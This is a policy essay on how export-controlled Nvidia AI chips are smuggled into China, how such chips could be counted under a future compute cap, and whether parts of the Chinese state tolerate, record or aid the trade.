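# China's tolerance of smuggled AI chips and the cost of counting them later

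## US chip controls, the Chinese gray market and what a compute cap would need

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones: the A100, its successors the H100 and H200, and the newer B200 and B300. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license, which it often refuses, to export the most capable AI chips to China. Smugglers have still brought large numbers of them into China, where dealers sell them on a gray market that operates openly or half-openly.

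The trade also matters for AI arms control. Governments could agree to a compute cap, a limit on computing power, though the United States and China have not done so. A country that accepted a cap would have to declare its hardware, and gray-market chips may not be recorded anywhere. Little published work connects smuggling with a future cap, so most claims about the link are inferred from evidence about one or the other.

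### Why the chips come in thousands, and how to count them

Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, and nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition. A training run of 10^26 operations (a one with 26 zeros) would take a single H100 about 8,000 years at a sustained 400 trillion useful operations a second. A cluster of 25,000 would finish in roughly four months, provided the chips could pass intermediate results to each other fast enough. That is why developers pack accelerators into servers and wire the servers together in one building, and why the speed of the links between chips was a factor in the first US controls.

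Because chip models differ so much in computing power, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would have the same total. The research group Epoch AI compares chips by dense 8-bit operations per second, a measure of raw arithmetic speed. In the tables of its *Diversion and resale* (2026), 400 A100s equal 126 H100e, and one B200 equals about 2.5. The unit doesn't account for memory, so an H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, counts as one H100e even though its larger and faster memory makes it better at running big models.

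US regulators use a related score, total processing performance (TPP), which CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes as a measure of how many operations a chip can perform per second. The formula multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 scores about 15,800.

### The controls, from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued the first rule. It covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some of the equipment for making them. Its stated purpose was to deny China computing power for military modernization, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence and surveillance (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). The rule restricted a chip only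 if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips for China that exchanged data more slowly.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test and began requiring a license for any data-center chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and high enough performance per unit of area. According to Export Compliance Daily, officials wanted the density test to catch the A800 and H800 and to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining more, smaller chips.

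Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with US export controls. By the time the United States imposed a license requirement on it in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s by Epoch AI's figures. The United States agreed to allow sales again in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

A larger reversal followed. On December 8, 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, and the rule that put this into effect followed on January 15, 2026, as JD Supra recounts. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved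 chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The conditions were heavy:

- Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to customers in the United States.
- A laboratory in the United States, independent of the seller and the buyer, had to test samples from every shipment.
- The applicant had to list remote users in China and several other countries, and the buyer had to screen its own customers.

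Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

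Two days later another rule took effect, aimed at routes around the controls. Chinese companies had been renting accelerators in foreign data centers, which US rules generally allowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license to supply chips to any data center worldwide that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users. It also requires a license for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because someone there might send them on, but it exempts companies with a US parent. And it formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

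In early December 2026 the position is roughly this:

- **Chips above the H200 class.** Applications to send a B200 or B300 to China still face a presumption of denial.
- **The H200.** Exporters may apply, but Nvidia has said it is not shipping, and Beijing restricts imports from its side.
- **Rented computing power.** Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, so until mid-February 2027, to get a license.
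- **Southeast Asia.** Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times, whose three sources left it unclear whether the halt was a pause for compliance work or something longer.

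These changes make it harder to sort Chinese hardware into legal and illegal imports later. An H20 exported to China in March 2025 needed no license, but an identical chip exported in May did. An H200 in a Chinese server room may have been smuggled in 2025 or sold under license in 2026, and nobody can tell which by looking at the chip, because the difference lies in the date and the paperwork.

### One chip under two laws

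In US usage, a smuggled chip is one that reached China in breach of US export controls. Bringing it into the country may often not have broken Chinese law.

If a company in Malaysia buys a server full of H100s, tells the seller that the machine will stay there, and then ships it to Shenzhen, the company breaks US law. The law covers later shipments between foreign countries as well as the first export. Chinese customs officers check whether the importer described the goods correctly, paid the duty and tax due, and held any import approval that China requires. An importer can meet all of these requirements without a US license, so the server can enter China lawfully.

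Selling export-controlled chips is not a crime in China, Epoch AI notes. Reporters who traveled through Hong Kong and several mainland cities for Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) said that in China "it's just a market." Beijing also does not accept that it owes Washington any help. A Chinese embassy spokesman quoted by Gerut accuses the United States of "abusing export control measures."

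Bringing a chip into China can also break Chinese law if someone deceived customs, for instance by misdescribing the servers, understating their value or carrying them past the checkpoint. China's smuggling offense covers evading customs supervision, import taxes or import restrictions. The holder of such a chip therefore risks penalties from Chinese authorities, while a buyer whose supplier declared the goods properly mainly risks US penalties.

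A correct declaration gives Chinese customs a record of the importer, date, value and product code, though a code for servers may give no information about the accelerators inside. A misdeclared chip leaves a false entry or none. It is unknown how many chips were declared correctly and how many were misdeclared. The cases that Epoch AI collected include models, quantities and prices, but not what the importer told Chinese customs.

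US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but its customs service is separate from the mainland's. A chip in Hong Kong can therefore have reached China under those rules before any mainland official has had reason to record it.

### From diversion to buyer

In most known cases, someone outside China buys accelerators through normal channels, often as complete servers, and lies about who will use them. The goods then move through one or more third countries. US prosecutors have alleged schemes of this kind worth up to $2.5 billion. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026).

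Brokers connect that supply with Chinese customers. Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through brokers, with a plausible range of 57% to 96%, and that end users import the rest themselves. Press investigations in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers. Many handled a few dozen chips at a time, but one described orders of 200 to 300 and another a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled through 2025 is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a very wide margin of uncertainty.

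Buyers range from technology companies to public institutions. C4ADS used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of much larger contracts. The number is tiny, but it shows that parts of the trade are already documented in official Chinese procurement records, though the information is scattered and the records were not compiled to count chips.

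Repair shops also alter some of the hardware after it arrives in China. Gamers Nexus visited shops that salvage parts from dead boards and rebuild them with more memory than Nvidia's own versions have. A count based on model names and factory specifications would get some of these boards wrong.

### What a cap would have to count

A compute cap can apply to three different things, and they make very different demands on a country's records.

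A **stock cap** limits the total computing power a country may hold, measured, for example, in millions of H100e. Every chip counts toward it, regardless of its location or use. The parties would first have to agree on which country each chip counts toward. A Chinese company that rents accelerators in Malaysia can train models on them without adding to the stock on Chinese soil. The US rule of November 2026 addresses this by using the location of the customer's headquarters, and a cap could do the same.

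A **site cap** limits the computing power in one data center. No agreement sets such a cap, but the November rule contains something close to a working definition. It requires a license once a data center provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across "linked" data centers, those networked to share resources and balance workloads as a single whole. Without this provision, an operator could split one large cluster among several buildings and stay under the limit in each.

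A **training-run cap** limits the number of operations used to train a single model, such as the 10^26 in the example above. Inspectors would care more about what the chips did, and for how long, than about who owns them.

Two kinds of record would support these limits. A baseline declaration is the first statement of holdings that a party to an agreement gives, against which the others check later changes. A ledger is the continuing record of which chips exist, who holds them and where they are. The two work like the opening balance and the later entries in a bank account:

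*holdings now = baseline + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped*

Accurate reporting of new chips does not correct an undercount in the first declaration. If a country declares 1 million H100e when it has 1.2 million, then adds 100,000 and reports them all, its ledger will show 1.1 million when it actually has 1.3 million. The 200,000 undeclared H100e will stay off the ledger until someone finds them or they wear out.

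Chip counts can disagree even for a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, while Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went, and the gap is visible only because there were two independent counts.

Of the three limits, a stock cap depends most on both records, because any uncounted chip makes the total wrong. A site cap can work with much less complete records. Inspectors need a reliable list of large data centers and a way to check what is inside them, and a few dozen gray-market chips in a university laboratory would fall below any likely threshold. A training-run cap needs records of use at every cluster big enough to matter. Scattered chips are again a minor problem, but a large cluster missing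 from the baseline would be a serious one, because nobody would know to ask what it had been running.

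## The case that Beijing gains by not recording smuggled chips

Beijing has a reason not to create a ledger of the AI chips in China. A ledger would make a future agreement easier to keep, but today it would also document violations of US export controls and name the Chinese parties involved. Smuggled chips help Chinese companies catch up with American ones whether or not officials have counted them, and a written count could leak. US prosecutors could then use it, Washington could sanction the buyers, and American negotiators could raise it in trade talks. If Beijing has reasoned this way, it is practicing deliberate blindness, meaning that it could collect the information but chooses not to because of these risks.

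The argument that Beijing gains by not recording smuggled chips is an inference, since nobody appears to have made it in print. The nearest published argument concerns American companies. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) point out that a US exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully. Exporters therefore have an incentive to "know as little as possible" about who ends up with their chips. Several people whom Gamers Nexus met while reporting on the trade in Asia used the same Chinese idiom, "open one eye, close one eye," though they may have meant officials, suppliers or themselves.

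### What the chips are worth, and what a record would expose

The benefit to China is large. Under Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the country's total computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese developers also had few good substitutes. Grunewald and Fist count 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips. By their figures, the best banned chip in mid-2025 was about seven times as fast for training as the best one US companies could legally export to China, and two to three times as fast as the best Chinese design. The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

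Catching up is also state policy. In a Communist Party journal in April 2026, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin called for a deeper "anti-blockade" struggle to advance AI and master key technologies, according to *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* (陳, 2026).

A record would put some of this at risk, because US investigators can often trace a chip toward China but have trouble once it is inside. Grunewald and Fist note that Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what the Bureau of Industry and Security can investigate there. The public trail can end there too. In October 2024, a company called Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that connect up to eight chips each, from Lenovo for $10.8 million after assuring Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States. The real buyer was a company in Shenzhen, which The Wire China says the court documents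 do not name.

A Chinese ledger with serial numbers would let an investigator look up a chip in the manufacturer's sales records, find its first purchaser, and connect that purchaser to the chip's holder in China. Grunewald and Fist list the serial numbers of smuggled devices, along with the identities of the exporter and the people involved, among the details that lead directly to enforcement.

Buyers of smuggled chips have reason to stay off any list that records them. In a Financial Times investigation, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, Wu and Olcott (2025) found that leading Chinese AI companies with global operations could not legally buy the banned chips or install them in their own data centers. Independent data center operators became key buyers instead, and sold the computing power as a service. Other customers were on the US Entity List,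 which names organizations that cannot receive controlled American goods without a license. A list that named the operators would give US officials a reason to ask who their customers were.

Chinese procurement records have already caused this kind of trouble. C4ADS, working with The New York Times, searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents for restricted chips and found buyers on the Entity List. In April 2026, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick, used Chinese military procurement documents to argue for tighter limits. It appeared as the House Foreign Affairs Committee prepared to discuss a package of bills on the subject.

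Evidence of smuggling also weakens the case for selling chips to China legally. The Trump administration had accepted the industry's argument that Beijing already had advanced technology, so American companies might as well compete there. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) reports that, after a large smuggling case in March 2026, some China experts replied that a country with comparable technology would not need to smuggle on that scale. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, demanded "No American AI chips to China." An official Chinese count would let him use Beijing's own numbers to argue against sales.

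Exposure can also close smuggling routes. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026) recounts that US inspectors visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024 and found advanced chips still in boxes, which they took as a sign that someone meant to send them on to China. The November 2026 licensing rule later covered Malaysia.

### Customs practice before September 2025

The main evidence about how Beijing treated the trade is one sentence in the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips* (October 2025), which says Chinese customs had "done little to prevent chip imports" as long as importers paid the duties. The newspaper attributed its account of the crackdown to people with knowledge of it but gave no source for this sentence, and Chinese customs did not respond to its questions. The claim does fit what lawyers told Wu and Olcott in July 2025, which was that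 receiving and selling restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China if the importer has paid the tariffs.

Sellers operated openly. They advertised on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and on Xiaohongshu, another large social media app, and some let buyers test the equipment before taking it away. Wu and Olcott estimate that distributors from Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips over three months in the spring and summer of 2025. A rack of eight B200s cost 3 to 3.5 million yuan (up to about $489,000), roughly 50% more than in the United States.

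Grunewald and Fist had found much the same in late 2024, when they searched Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao, three well-known Chinese online platforms. They counted 57 listings for servers with export-controlled chips and 75 for single cards, though they warn that some were probably fake. Open selling also outlasted the customs crackdown. In November 2026 The Washington Post found banned Nvidia chips for sale at Huaqiangbei, an electronics market in Shenzhen. Political Wire's *Top Nvidia Chips Are Still Being Sold in China* (2026) quotes the Post's observation that the market is a few miles from the state villa where President Trump had met Xi Jinping the week before.

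So officials tolerated the trade, and they could hardly have missed it, but they could have let chips in and still recorded them. The Financial Times reported that once the crackdown began, some customs officials checked whether companies had previously made false declarations about advanced chips. They would have needed some record of those imports to do this, so customs seems to have kept at least part of the information that a ledger would need.

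### Not knowing, not enforcing and not counting

Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, argued in *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012) that ignorance can help an institution deny liability after something has gone wrong, because critics have to show what it knew and when. US export regulations try to deny companies this defense by treating willful avoidance of the facts as evidence of knowledge. No court applies that test to the Chinese state. If a dealer in Shenzhen sells smuggled chips and no official has a list of them, Beijing can say that a private company may have broken a foreign law and that the matter is not its concern.

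McGoey's idea fits the incentive well, but it implies that someone roughly knows what they are avoiding. It would not apply to an official who had never heard of H100s. Evidence of a strategy would show that someone who could guess the answer decided not to ask.

In *Forbearance* (2016), the political scientist Alisha Holland studied why Latin American politicians let street vendors and squatters break the law. She defined forbearance as the "intentional and revocable" nonenforcement of law, and argued that politicians often use it to win votes. Her main problem was telling forbearance apart from weakness, since the street stays crowded whether the mayor won't clear the vendors or can't. One clue is whether enforcement varies with the politician's interests or with the resources available.

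The word "revocable" fits Chinese customs, which mobilized teams at major ports within weeks in the fall of 2025 and so could probably have inspected more shipments earlier. The concept of forbearance fits badly in other respects. Selling a smuggled chip breaks no Chinese law, so Beijing has no law to refrain from enforcing unless the importer cheated customs. Forbearance also doesn't require ignorance. A mayor can know where every street vendor works and still leave them alone, and Beijing could likewise tolerate the chip trade while keeping a complete list of the chips.

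James Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale, gave an explanation of what states fail to count that assumes less calculation on their part. *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments made people and land "legible," meaning simple enough to record and manage from the center, by imposing permanent surnames, standard measures and property maps. Governments recorded what they needed for purposes such as taxation and conscription and left out the rest. Early German scientific foresters, for example, measured the timber a forest would yield and ignored most of its other uses.

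A customs service that collects import taxes needs to know a server's value and tariff category. It has much less need to know whether the server holds eight H100s or eight H200s, or which building it will end up in. On Scott's account, therefore, the records would have much the same gap even if nobody had deliberately left the chips out.

### When recording pays

The incentive can be written as a simple rule. Suppose Beijing can record the smuggled chips now or leave them unrecorded. Let *p* be the chance that a record leaks and *L* the loss if it does, so the expected cost of recording is *pL*. Let *q* be the chance that China later agrees to a cap and has to count the chips after all, and *M* the extra cost of counting them late. The expected cost of leaving them unrecorded is *qM*. Recording now pays only if

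*qM > pL*

If a leak and a late count would do equal damage, Beijing should keep a record only if it thinks a cap is more likely than a leak. Nobody has published estimates for China of how likely a leak or a cap is, or of how much damage a leak or a late count would do. The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units of damage, to show how the rule works.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | *pL* | *q* | *M* | *qM* | Record now? |
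|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many offices share a ledger with names | 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 0.10 | 60 | 6 | No |
| A few officials hold the same ledger | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.10 | 60 | 6 | Yes |
| Officials record totals without names | 0.20 | 20 | 4 | 0.10 | 30 | 3 | No |
| Talks make a cap much more likely | 0.20 | 100 | 20 | 0.50 | 60 | 30 | Yes |

In the third row, *M* is only the part of the late cost that counting totals would save, because inspectors would still need to find the individual chips.

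The chance of a leak depends mostly on how many people can see the record. A ledger that dealers, data centers and local officials all update could leak from many more places than a file in one ministry. Chinese security work has leaked before. In February 2024, a large set of internal documents from i-Soon, a contractor for Chinese police and intelligence agencies, appeared online.

*L* should include only the damage from what Washington doesn't already know, so each indictment or embarrassing procurement notice lowers it. Outsiders have also found some chips without a ledger. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports banned chips at one of China's main telecom operators. *L* is higher when Chinese companies still have something to lose. A company that Washington has approved to buy H200s could lose that approval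 if a ledger showed that it also held smuggled chips. This threat is weaker now that Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 to China, and it would disappear for a company that no longer wanted anything from American suppliers. Trade negotiations also raise *L*, because a leak during them would do more harm than one at another time.

The relevant *q* is the chance of a cap while the chips are still worth counting. Inspectors in 2035 will have little interest in an A100 that reached Shenzhen in 2023. If a cap is distant or unlikely, Beijing therefore has almost no reason to record anything today. If talks became serious, *q* could rise quickly, and Beijing could start a ledger then. By that point it would have lost track of some earlier arrivals, but it could still count others. It could never take back a leaked list, which favors waiting.

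*M* grows as owners resell, move and alter chips, and it would be higher under a stock cap than under a site cap.

The rule leaves out the ledger's uses outside arms control, which could overturn it. A ledger would help officials decide where to build power lines and which companies need domestic chips first, and judge how far Chinese AI depends on hardware that Washington can cut off. If these uses are worth *B*, recording is the better choice when *qM + B > pL*. With the numbers in the first row, a *B* above 14 would be enough. A government that wants to steer its AI industry might well value the information more than that, and the case for deliberately not recording the chips holds only if Beijing does not.

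### A secret list, weak capacity or divided agencies

The second row of the table points to the most obvious objection, which is that Beijing could record everything and keep the records secret. It already hides some buyers' names in official procurement data, which The Wire China says generally indicates a sensitive organization under state control. The Ministry of State Security may also have its own files. It has helped Chinese companies smuggle chips, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026).

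A defender of not recording could reply that a secret list is less likely to leak but would do more damage if it did. It would prove that the government knew, which would destroy the deniability that McGoey describes. If this doubles *L* to 200, a 5% chance of a leak gives an expected loss of 10, and recording is no longer worthwhile. But this reply works only if Beijing values deniability highly. That is doubtful, because Chinese officials openly reject the US controls and the trade they would be admitting to is legal under Chinese law.

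Procurement records are a stronger objection, because a government that wanted to avoid written evidence could most easily start with its own offices, and Chinese public bodies have named banned chips in official documents for years. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a business intelligence company. Many were notices that named Nvidia products and that the buyers had published through official military procurement channels. Tom's Hardware, citing The New York Times' coverage of the study, reports about 500 instances in which units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, were trying to get Nvidia chips.

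Civilian bodies did the same. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists a contract for four A100s at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The academy, a state-owned institute under the industry ministry, also publishes estimates of China's computing power. The practice continued after customs tightened its checks in the fall of 2025. According to WireScreen, Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026.

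These documents cover a tiny share of the smuggled chips, and most private purchases would never appear in them. Still, they make it unlikely that there is a general instruction to leave such chips unrecorded, at least for public buyers. Costello also found that records frequently disguised American accelerators inside "domestic" Chinese server systems, so an official in Beijing who relied on them could unintentionally undercount foreign chips.

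Weak capacity explains some of the gap in China's records. Grunewald and Fist report that smugglers have labeled shipments as tea or toys. Customs officers cannot open every box, so some imports go unrecorded. But weak capacity is a poor explanation for the lack of records on chips sold openly, which foreign researchers found by searching ordinary shopping sites. Any Chinese agency that wanted a rough list of dealers could have made one the same way.

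The explanation that information was divided among agencies fits more of the evidence. Wu and Olcott estimate that Gate of the Era, one of the largest sellers of B200s in 2025, sold close to $400 million worth. Company filings listed its founding date, shareholders and address, and its registered office was in a government-run industrial park for cryptography companies. Customs would have had a declaration for any of its racks that were imported openly, and the tax authorities would have had its returns if it filed them. Each office could have held some of the information for its own purposes, but unless someone had the job of combining it, there would have been no count of chips, even if every office did its work properly.

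The two risks also fall on different people. A leaked record would hurt companies, their local governments and the diplomats handling trade talks, while a late count would burden negotiators and inspectors whose jobs may not exist yet. The rule assumes that Beijing is one decision maker weighing *pL* against *qM*, but a customs officer would have no reason to think about a compute cap, and it is quite possible that nobody has ever had to make that comparison.

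The incentive to avoid a named, widely shared ledger is therefore real, but there is little sign that it guided anyone's decision. Scott's explanation, that officials recorded what their own work required, accounts for the known facts with fewer assumptions. An order telling customs to stop asking for chip models would favor deliberate blindness instead, as would a national survey of data centers that left out foreign accelerators even though the operators knew exactly what they had. No such order or survey has come to light.

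## The case that parts of the Chinese state already know and help

Several Chinese state bodies have recorded some of the smuggled chips, though nobody has shown that Beijing keeps a count. Loan filings at the central bank contain the serial numbers of servers with banned processors. Universities and military units have published what they wanted to buy. The New York Times reports that China's main spy agency has helped companies smuggle chips in. On this reading, officials know a good deal about the smuggled chips, but they keep the information in separate places and some of it secret.

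### The Ministry of State Security's working group

The New York Times reported on November 21, 2026, that the Ministry of State Security had spent at least two years working to overcome Western restrictions on chips. The minister, Chen Yixin, set up a team for this purpose that reports directly to him. According to *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (Faisal, 2026), the team's tasks are to help Chinese companies acquire advanced chips and smuggle them into the country, and to collect intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains.

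The reporters interviewed serving and former security and intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. These officials may have read intercepted messages or agents' reports that no journalist could obtain, so their accounts are some evidence. But some of them have served a government that is trying to stop the trade. And because allied services share reports, officials in different countries could be repeating claims from a single source. There seems to be no public figure for how many chips the team helped bring in.

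Chen's own writing supports the claim about priorities but not the one about smuggling. 陳 reports that in 2026 the ministry added overcoming Western technology restrictions to its goals. Chen's April article on the "anti-blockade" struggle used the familiar slogan that China cannot get key technologies by asking, buying or begging. Chinese leaders normally use that slogan to argue for developing technology at home, not for smuggling it in from abroad.

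China publicly rejected as "pure fabrication" the allegation that the ministry had used a businesswoman, Alice Huang, to spy on Nvidia's chief executive, according to Nagaland Post's *China’s spy agency made AI chips priority* (2026). But the ministry did not answer the newspaper's questions about the chip campaign.

If the account is accurate, the ministry knows about at least the shipments it helped with, and it may know details about them that appear nowhere else. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYT*, a Turkish summary of the report, quotes Alex Joske, a specialist on Chinese intelligence at the consultancy Garnaut Global, as saying that the ministry has no qualms about using people as sources without telling them whom they are working for. Such a broker could move servers for the ministry while believing that the customer was an ordinary company. The paperwork would show a private sale, and only the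 ministry could connect it with the state.

The campaign would also have overlapped with the customs crackdown that began in the fall of 2025, so one part of the government would have been helping restricted chips enter the country while another was stopping them at the ports. The ministry might have helped only a few favored companies, which would make the overlap less strange. Even then, it would be hard to treat the Chinese government as a single actor that either knows about the chips or doesn't.

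### Public money and the companies around Megaspeed

One day before the spy agency story, The New York Times reported that about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding had passed through companies tied to Alice Huang's family or business associates. Huang founded Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose missing processors nobody has publicly explained. The money paid for technology projects, including data centers that received Nvidia chips. The newspaper relied on corporate filings and a confidential analysis by the private intelligence firm Strider Technologies, so outsiders can check only part of the work.

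The newspaper also found extensive links between these companies and state-owned defense contractors that supply the People's Liberation Army. It described the links as largely indirect, and Nagaland Post notes that the research did not establish whether the military had used the data centers' computing power.

The $3.6 billion went to a range of projects, so it is not the value of the chips. Officials may have approved a grant based on a project's land, power supply and planned capacity, without knowing which processors would go into the building or how they would cross the border. The funding is therefore good evidence that the state helped create demand for restricted chips, but weaker evidence that it knowingly paid for smuggling.

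Reuters found the same pattern well beyond this group of companies. Its reporters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and corporate disclosures, and found projects and equipment deals worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) tied to restricted Nvidia processors. Local government ventures, state-owned engineering groups and universities were among those involved, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026). The total mixes planned investments, signed contracts and completed installations, so it can't be converted into a number of chips. But it does mean restricted hardware was a normal item in local planning documents, from the coastal technology hubs to remote western provinces.

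### Serial numbers at the central bank

The closest thing to a Chinese record of smuggled chips is a registry run by China's central bank, which lists equipment that companies have pledged as security for loans or leased from a finance company. The registry is meant to stop borrowers from pledging the same machine twice, so each entry has to identify the machine precisely, often by serial number.

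Reporters from The New York Times reviewed hundreds of pages of these filings, which never mention Nvidia and describe the equipment only as "AI high-performance servers" or "modules." To find out which processors were inside, the reporters looked up the serial numbers on the websites of Super Micro and Gigabyte, the companies that built the servers. They identified nearly 400 servers at companies linked to Huang and her family in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. Most contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained newer Blackwell chips (The Straits Times, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, 2026).

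Many of the filings predate the December 2025 reversal on H200 sales, so any H200s in those filings cannot have been licensed under the new policy. If each server held eight chips, as is usual, the servers found would contain roughly 3,200 chips in total, or about 0.5% of Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power.

Bloomberg used the same method on a single, much more powerful machine. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, for a loan of 96 million yuan. A public warranty database showed that Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte would not say who first bought it, and how it reached China remains unclear.

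A second borrower in Bloomberg's story, Shanghai Kezhan, is more relevant to what the state knew. In late 2025 it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. In the loan documents, Kezhan described a server with GB200 chips, which are also Blackwells, and listed 32 servers with H200s. If the lender read those documents, a state-owned company knew it was lending to a firm with banned American hardware.

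Reuters also searched the registry and found records of up to 764 servers and modules worth $270 million, according to The News International's *Firms linked to Alice Huang get exposed* (2026). An arm of AVIC, the state-backed aviation and defense conglomerate, financed 128 servers worth $57 million and leased them to a data center company, according to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026). The records do not show that these servers held chips barred from export to China, or when and how they entered the country.

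One entry Reuters found is specific enough to test. It covers 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, 1,024 chips in all, and gives their computing power as 989 petaflops, or 989,000 trillion operations a second. That is about 966 trillion operations a second per chip. An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so the chips could be H100s. They could also be H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed and which Nvidia could legally ship to China until October 2023. A central bank official who did this calculation still wouldn't know whether the chips had been exported in breach of US rules.

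Probably no official worked out the total. Under Chinese rules the parties to a loan enter the details themselves, and the registry does not verify them. The central bank holds the serial numbers, but its staff have not necessarily read them.

### Chips on China Telecom's network

In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, found signs of 32 Nvidia B300 chips on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned operator. Liu's *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* reports that Lava saw them through monitoring systems linked to the network. The systems used DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that publishes readings of chips' temperature, workload and faults so that a company's engineers can watch them on a dashboard. Anyone could view the readings without a password, according to *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (2026), an article on the Hungarian hardware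 site HardverFokusz.hu.

Tom's Hardware notes that Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. They also may not belong to China Telecom, which sells connections and hosting to other businesses, so an address on its network could lead to a customer's machine. And 32 chips would fill only four ordinary servers. Nvidia responded that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket." The find neither supports nor refutes that, because Lava could see only systems whose operators had forgotten to secure them.

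Even so, the way Lava found the chips shows some of what counting them would take. To keep the servers running, operators use software that reports each chip's model and how hard it is working, second by second. If Beijing lacks this information, it is because nobody has collected it from the operators.

### What public buyers wrote down

The most public evidence comes from military and university purchasing offices. WireScreen studied 3,800 military and government procurement records and found roughly 500 attempts to get Nvidia chips, from nearly every branch of the armed forces, according to Tom's Hardware, citing The New York Times. Some came from units that work on simulated nuclear explosions, war games and cyberattacks. One cybersecurity unit wanted servers with A100s to run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords.

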